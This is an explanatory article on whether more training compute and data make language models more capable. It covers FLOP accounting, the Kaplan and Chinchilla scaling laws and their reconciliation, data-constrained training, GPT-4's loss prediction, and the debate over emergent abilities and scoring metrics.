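# Does more training compute and data make AI models more capable? The evidence from scaling experiments and successive model generations

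## What are training compute, capability and a model generation?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Since about 2020, developers have trained larger models on more text with more computing power, which researchers call scaling. The larger models have usually done better on tests. AI companies rely on this pattern when they decide how much to invest in the next training run, and many AI forecasts extrapolate from it. Whether the evidence supports those forecasts depends on exactly what grew from one model to the next and exactly what improved, which people often leave vague when they call models "bigger" or "better".

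### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To make a prediction, a program combines them with numbers that represent the input text, using multiplication and addition. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The input text is split into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often several. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3.

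Training sets the model's parameters in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and code. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from a mixture of filtered web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but often awkward to use for anything else.

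Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how the parameters change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. This is a useful simplification, though the line between the stages can be unclear.

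### How to count training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it as a common measure of the compute that goes into training a model. It is a count of work done. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed.)

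Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out an approximation that researchers still use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which runs a token through the model, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the model's intermediate results. Each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

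For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used a slightly more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion, and got 3.14 × 10²³. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, equates 10²⁷ FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take the laptop about 9,500 years.

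The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, the missing term adds only about 1.4% for a model with GPT-3's dimensions. Studies also differ in which parameters they count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, whereas DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them. Vocabulary embeddings make up well under 1% of GPT-3's parameters but nearly a third of those in the smallest model in the GPT-3 paper, so the choice can distort comparisons among small models. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should count only the active parameters.

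Training compute is counted differently for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, another to check it against a reference model, and the usual 6 operations per parameter for the learning itself. The total is roughly 10 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for pretraining.

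"Training compute" normally covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it, which also use a lot of compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. It guessed that training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost somewhat less than $500 million. The analysis also raises an unsettled question: if a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, should the small model's total include the compute that went into the large one?

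Outsiders mostly have to estimate these figures. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model entries, all for models with public weights or training materials, and found that only two met its criterion for disclosing the compute of the final run. Several others gave partial figures, such as hours of chip time. Companies with closed models seldom disclose their compute either. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave an upper bound in December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP (reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

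### Why the compute axis is logarithmic

Brown and colleagues trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, using between 2.25 × 10²⁰ and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for each. On an ordinary axis 14 centimetres long, with the largest model at the right-hand end, the other seven would lie within about a centimetre of zero, and the smallest would be only a tenth of a millimetre from it. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, takes up the same length whether it starts from 10²⁰ or from 10²⁵, so all eight models are easy to tell apart.

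Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes a scaling law as just an equation for how a model's loss falls as compute or some other quantity grows. The usual form is a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. With both axes logarithmic, a power law is a straight line, which also makes it easy for forecasters to extend. But the straight line obscures how quickly the compute grows, since each equal step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

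### Loss and benchmark scores

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting text that the developer kept out of training. The developer calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If the test text is "She poured the tea into the blue cup", two invented models might score as follows on the last four tokens.

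| Correct next token | Probability from model A | Negative log | Probability from model B | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| into | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| blue | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cup | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.15** | | **0.79** |

Model B has the lower loss, so it is the better predictor. Giving the correct token a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, but giving it a low probability adds a lot. "Blue" alone accounts for half of model A's total. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

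This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set. This means the geometric average of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 40%.

Two losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. This makes comparisons between companies rare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes one exception. It quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who said Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model,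 which scored 0.819, with OpenAI's because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and already used the same tokenizer.

Capability is what a model can do. It can't be measured directly, so researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer jobs for a model that works as an agent. A benchmark score is the share of these tasks that the model gets right, whereas loss is an average over all the tokens of a text, important or not. The score is closer to what users care about, but it depends more on how the model is tested. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the same GPT-3 model scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% when the prompt included one worked example and 71.2% when it included several. Researchers use the term elicitation for the prompts,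 tools, settings and effort used to draw out a model's abilities.

The two measures can also diverge. Pachocki himself lists as one drawback, according to Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning before an answer does not reduce the loss at all, though it greatly increases what a model can do. That reasoning uses compute when the model answers, called test-time compute, which is not part of the training total. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models score close to 100%, as they did on most benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4. Loss has a minimum above zero, because no one could predict every word of a text, but nobody knows what that minimum is.

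Any single benchmark is useful for only a short time, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one estimated capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has an internal version called AECI.

### A generation is a product label

When people say that AI improves with each generation, they usually mean a developer's major releases in a named sequence, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. For some years, the whole numbers in OpenAI's model names were also a rough guide to scale. Epoch AI estimates that each whole-number release used around 100 times the training compute of the one before.

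Developers don't have to keep to that, and OpenAI did not. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with the intention of calling it GPT-5. If so, OpenAI gave the name to a different, smaller training run for commercial reasons, and a chart with "GPT-5" on its horizontal axis would have looked quite different if the first attempt had kept the name.

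Models with the same generation label can also differ greatly in training compute. Brown and colleagues gave the name GPT-3 Small to a model with 125 million parameters, fewer than a tenth of GPT-2's 1.5 billion. A label can also change when pretraining barely does. Using OpenAI's published losses, thezvi found little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Islam and Zaman examined sequences from other developers that mix new designs with older models that had received further pretraining, and they warn against treating these as uniformly comparable generations.

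A buyer can infer from a new version number that the developer considers the whole package a step forward. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 flagship, is subtitled "A new generation of intelligence" and credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence that more compute makes better models comes from controlled scaling series, comparisons across many developers' models, and comparisons of one developer's successive releases. These sources differ mainly in how much they hold constant.

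In a controlled scaling series, a single team trains a set of models by one recipe and changes only their size, the amount of data or the compute. For example, Brown and colleagues trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens from the same data mixture, used the same basic architecture and ran the same tests. They adjusted some training settings to suit each size, as is normal practice. If the larger models in such a series do better, size and the compute that goes with it are the obvious explanation. However, the result is established only for that recipe and the range of sizes the team trained.

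A comparison across developers plots existing models on a common compute axis. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a search for tasks on which larger models do worse, compared models including GPT-2, Anthropic's early models, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and OPT. The compute figures for Gopher and Chinchilla came from private correspondence. Where no figure was available, the researchers estimated compute as 6ND and left out fine-tuning. Careful testers can give every model the same test in the same way, but they can't hold constant the data, architecture or post-training, which vary between developers and tend to improve over the same years in which compute grows. The advantage of such a comparison is that it covers many more models, including some far too expensive to train merely as an experiment.

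Successive releases from one developer, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, can differ in compute, data, architecture, post-training and elicitation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The tests often change too, because the old ones have become too easy. Each developer also has only a handful of generations to compare. Still, most people have seen these comparisons for themselves, and popular forecasts most often start from them.

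## How does loss change with compute and data in controlled experiments?

Controlled scaling experiments are the strongest evidence that scale itself matters. In these experiments, loss falls smoothly but slowly as model size, data or training compute grows. Since 2020 researchers have argued about the exact numbers, especially about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text, but nobody has overturned the basic pattern.

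### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on pages from the same collection that they had kept out of training. Then they fitted a power law for each of model size, dataset size and compute, using cases where the other two were not limiting the model's performance.

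| What grows | Fitted exponent | Fall in loss per doubling | Fall in loss per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute, divided as well as possible | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The compute exponent matters most for forecasts. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and then to 2.38 with another tenfold increase. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. This trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten eventually.

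Other design choices made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2's design. Although the models had trained only on web pages, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell with model size at nearly the same rate as their loss on web pages, with a roughly constant gap between the two. So the larger models had learned more than the peculiarities of one collection of web pages.

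Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that, to make the best use of ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only about 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, even though Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was about three times the size of GPT-3.

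### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave quite different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best use of a compute budget.

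One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and record which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. Models that were too small did badly, and so did models that were too large, because the budget then covered too few tokens. The loss therefore formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Finally, the team fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

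L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The first shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the second as D grows. The constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. Because the two terms are separate, making a model larger does not reduce the loss that comes from too little data.

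All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. For Gopher's compute budget, the best model would be about a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on over four times as much text, or about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained that model and called it Chinchilla.

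The table below works through the formula for both models, using the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
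| Floor (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.9996** | **1.9739** |

Gopher was so large that the model-size term adds little to its predicted loss, while its shortage of training data adds much more. For Chinchilla, the two terms are nearly equal. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.026 lower than Gopher's, and at this scale a reduction of that size takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, a model with about 47 billion parameters, trained on about 890 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute.

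Results from the real models supported this. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from varied sources, and did better on most of the tasks they tried. They advised some caution about the losses because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. The comparison also covered only one pair of large models and was not perfectly controlled, since they had switched to a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly modified the tokenizer.

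### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run, and the final loss is lower if this schedule matches the run's length. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for all their models and treated losses from partway through those runs as the results of shorter ones. This made short training look less effective than it is, which distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and data.

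*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the gap to Kaplan's decision to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. This omission matters most for small models, and many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters. A simulation of the Chinchilla study that used Kaplan's way of counting and similarly small models produced exponents close to Kaplan's. On this account, the 2020 advice was reasonably accurate for small models but failed when developers extended it to models a hundred times larger.

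The Chinchilla study had its own mistake in how the formula was fitted. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their data points instead of adding them up, which put the numbers on the wrong scale. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this.

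Two of the paper's results had already suggested an error. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The paper also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthens the study's main conclusion. It also raises the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82, leaving less room for loss to fall.

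The two laws also differ in that only Chinchilla's has a floor, which matters more the further one extrapolates. In Kaplan's pure power law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same 11%. In the Chinchilla formula, only the part above the floor shrinks, by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute, if the compute is divided well between model size and data. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.55, of which 0.74 lies above the floor, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers the total by about 10%, close to Kaplan's figure. From Chinchilla's compute, the same increase lowers the total by less than 3%, from 1.97 to 1.92. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the two laws behave similarly within a certain range and very differently beyond it. For a 10,000-fold increase from Chinchilla's compute,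 Kaplan's law gives a 37% fall in loss and the corrected Chinchilla formula about 6%.

Other scaling studies have similar problems. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed scaling studies and found that they differ in the equation they fit, the training set-up and the fitting method, any of which can change a study's conclusions. Weng (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, but devotes a section to how tricky they are to fit. The post includes a simulation in which readers can change the noise in the data, the number of decimal places in the losses or the range of models in the fit. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, small changes of this kind can lead to completely different extrapolations.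 It seems safest to treat the downward trend in loss as well established, the roughly equal growth of model size and data as fairly well established, and any precise loss predicted far beyond the fitted range as a guess.

### What happens when the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula is based on models trained without repeating any text. Avoiding repetition is hard for large models, because under the formula a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG would need about 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. A developer without enough text can train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch.

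Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition costs. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. One of their 8.7-billion-parameter models made four passes over 44 billion tokens, while another made a single pass over 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. To describe the results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the amount of fresh text that the repeated text is worth:

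D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. With 1 trillion unique tokens, four passes are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, nearly the full 4 trillion, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 trillion. No number of passes is worth more than 16 trillion, so near that limit, using more compute to repeat the data achieves almost nothing.

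Repeating data can even do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise again in some heavily repeated runs, as the models began to overfit, memorising their training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Their formula did not account for this rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues added a penalty for it in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. They fitted it to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that each extra pass through the data does more harm than the one before.

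The two formulas lead to opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested putting extra compute mainly into more passes, with the model growing somewhat more slowly. Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain compute budget, it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes. They tested both approaches with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, as the older formula recommends, reached a loss of 2.96. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, as their own formula recommends, reached 2.88. (These losses are the natural logarithms of the reported perplexities, 19.34 and 17.73.) This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results, though the experiments were tiny by commercial standards.

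Developers can also train models in ways that get more out of limited text. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70% with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined a similar approach with larger models, repeated passes and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. In experiments on just 200 million tokens, the estimated best achievable loss matched that of a standard method with about five times as much data. The amount of text available therefore does not set a fixed limit on loss, but reducing loss further without more text takes better methods as well as more compute.

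Making a model larger can compensate for only a limited shortage of training data. The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* calculates from the original Chinchilla constants that, starting from a well-balanced model, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold. With the corrected constants, the reduction is about sevenfold. The essay estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, far more than these published experiments on repetition used. Outsiders can't check whether four passes over the same data are still nearly harmless at that scale.

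### Why developers train small models past the Chinchilla ratio

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. But a company that sells access to a model also has to run it, and a model with half the parameters takes about half the compute to run.

According to the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, or a little over 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but it would use less compute for each token it processed for users. After about 2.5 trillion of those tokens, its total compute use would be lower than Chinchilla's. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's whole gap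 above the floor.

*Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, says Meta trained Llama 3 far past the Chinchilla ratio to make it cheaper to run. Two models with the same training compute can differ in loss because one developer put more weight on low running costs, so training compute is an imperfect guide to loss when comparing commercial models.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

A formula can fit past results well and still fail on the next model, so the best test is a prediction made in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted the formula

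L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the floor and b is negative, so that the loss falls as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss. According to the report, the prediction was highly accurate.

This is a much longer extrapolation than Chinchilla's. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute comparisons was about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. OpenAI's success also depended on training methods designed to behave predictably at every scale. The company spent much of the project developing them because it was impractical to tune a model as large as GPT-4 by trial and error. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI didn't disclose the compute figures behind its curve and used its own internal code as the test text. Even so, the result is good evidence that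 a developer who keeps its methods fixed can predict roughly what loss a far larger run will reach.

These results depend on keeping methods fixed. A different vocabulary or tokenizer changes the constants in a scaling law, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that their values had no fundamental meaning. Chinchilla's floor of 1.82 is also an estimate for one mixture of text and one tokenizer. The advice on balancing model size and data applies more widely. Hoffmann and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second collection of web text and with computer code, although Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data. Developers also change their methods between generations, so the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models in late 2026 come from less controlled experiments.

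The formulas also predict only loss. A developer who knows that a model's loss will fall from 2.00 to 1.97 can't tell from that which additional exam questions it will answer correctly. OpenAI used smaller models to forecast both GPT-4's loss and its results on part of a programming test, but reported that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

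## Does a lower loss mean better performance on tasks?

Within one family of models trained the same way, a lower loss usually comes with better average performance on tasks. Performance on individual tasks is much less regular. On some tasks it stays at the level of guessing until the loss has fallen a long way, and on a few it gets worse as the loss falls. Part of this irregularity comes from how researchers score the answers, and they disagree about how much.

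### GPT-3's eight sizes

The eight GPT-3 models are a good test because they form a controlled scaling series. Brown and colleagues found that the models' loss followed the earlier power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure, if any. The table shows the scores of four of the models on six tasks, in per cent. Each prompt contained 32 to 100 worked examples.

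| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tasks) | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 (does one sentence follow from another?) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
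| Restoring a reversed word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The general-knowledge score rose with every increase in size. The addition score, by contrast, was still only 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters, then reached 55.5% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. Memorised sums probably explain little of this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17.

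On other tasks, larger models did little better than smaller ones. Each ANLI question has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%, and only the largest model did noticeably better. On Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest model scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. None of the models could restore reversed words. One likely reason is that GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which cover about 0.7 of a word on average, rather than as individual letters.

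An average score across benchmarks can rise smoothly even when the score on one task jumps and the score on another doesn't improve at all. Brown and colleagues found that the mean score over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and faster when the prompt included worked examples, but they warned against treating that average as a rigorous benchmark in itself.

### Models with the same loss get similar scores

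In the GPT-3 series, the larger models also used more compute and had a lower loss, so the final results can't show whether size, compute or loss matters most for task performance. Researchers can separate these factors by comparing copies of the models saved partway through training, because a large model early in training may have the same loss as a small model at the end.

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used such copies of Meta's OPT models, in six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested the copies on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Models with the same loss had similar average accuracy, whatever their size. At equal training compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest. Larger models did better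 when trained on the same number of tokens. Both results make sense if size helps mainly by lowering the loss.

A second experiment, reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), supports this finding. The researchers trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of test questions, the scores of different-sized models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss.

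The pattern depends on both teams having kept the training text and the tokenizer fixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two different collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the loss was measured on web pages, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code. So a lower loss is a fairly reliable sign of better task performance within a model family, but a weaker one between models with different training data.

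### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

GPT-3's ability to do addition is an example of what researchers call an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines this as an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collects examples from several model families, and a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 in the 2022 paper's appendix.

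On MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Some techniques also started to work only at a certain scale. For Google's LaMDA models, prompting for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ FLOP.

WiC shows how this can mislead a forecaster. After GPT-3 failed the test, Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. But Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later did better than chance without such a change. It was trained with about eight times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter version, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and did not do better than chance.

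Wei and colleagues thought the threshold for an ability could change, and expected better training data, for example, to let it appear in a smaller model. Most model families contain only a few sizes, which leaves large gaps in their evidence. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a score that rises between those sizes may have risen suddenly or gradually.

### How the scoring rule can produce a jump

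In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, the rule for turning a model's outputs into a score.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

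| Chance of getting each token right | Average loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are correct, improving from 0.60 to 0.70 on each token adds only about 2 percentage points to the final score, while improving from 0.80 to 0.90 adds about 24. A chart of whole-answer scores would therefore barely change at first and then rise steeply, even though the models improve steadily on each token. A short test can hide the early improvement completely, because a model with a 0.006 chance of answering each question correctly is more likely than not to score zero on 100 questions.

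Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored models on addition problems with a metric that gave credit for partly correct answers, the models got more and more digits right as they grew, and the sudden jump disappeared. Wei and colleagues had already noticed something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even though their scores were still flat.

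Xia and colleagues got a similar result without changing the metric. They looked at tasks on which the scores of fully trained models jumped suddenly with model size, then followed the scores throughout training. With many more data points, the growth looked smooth, though scores on individual tasks fluctuated a good deal.

### What the choice of metric doesn't explain

Only some of the examples involve long answers. Wei and colleagues also collected many multiple-choice tasks, where small errors can't add up over a chain of ten tokens. They pointed out, too, that how the final answer is scored can't explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than chance.

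The experiments by Du and colleagues are the best evidence that some flat stretches are real. Eight of their 12 tests improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. After that the scores climbed gradually. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. (The value itself applies only to their text and tokenizer.)

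Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam tests with continuous metrics, which change gradually as the model's probabilities change. One metric, the probability of the correct option, stayed flat until the same threshold. Another, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, which a model with no knowledge can get by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

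These findings can be reconciled with the smooth growth in Xia and colleagues' data, because a smooth curve can stay flat for a long time before it bends upwards. Xia and colleagues also found that accuracy on their sudden-jump tasks rose steeply once the loss fell below about 2.1. Calling an ability "emergent" seems reasonable if it means that the ability was hard to predict from the results of small models, but misleading if it suggests that the ability appeared all at once.

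For many tasks, only a completely correct answer is useful, because a program with one wrong token may not run and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Forecasting when models will become useful for such tasks still requires predicting a score that counts only completely correct answers. Measuring the loss on the correct answer helps to show that models are improving, but Wei and colleagues noted that it did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise.

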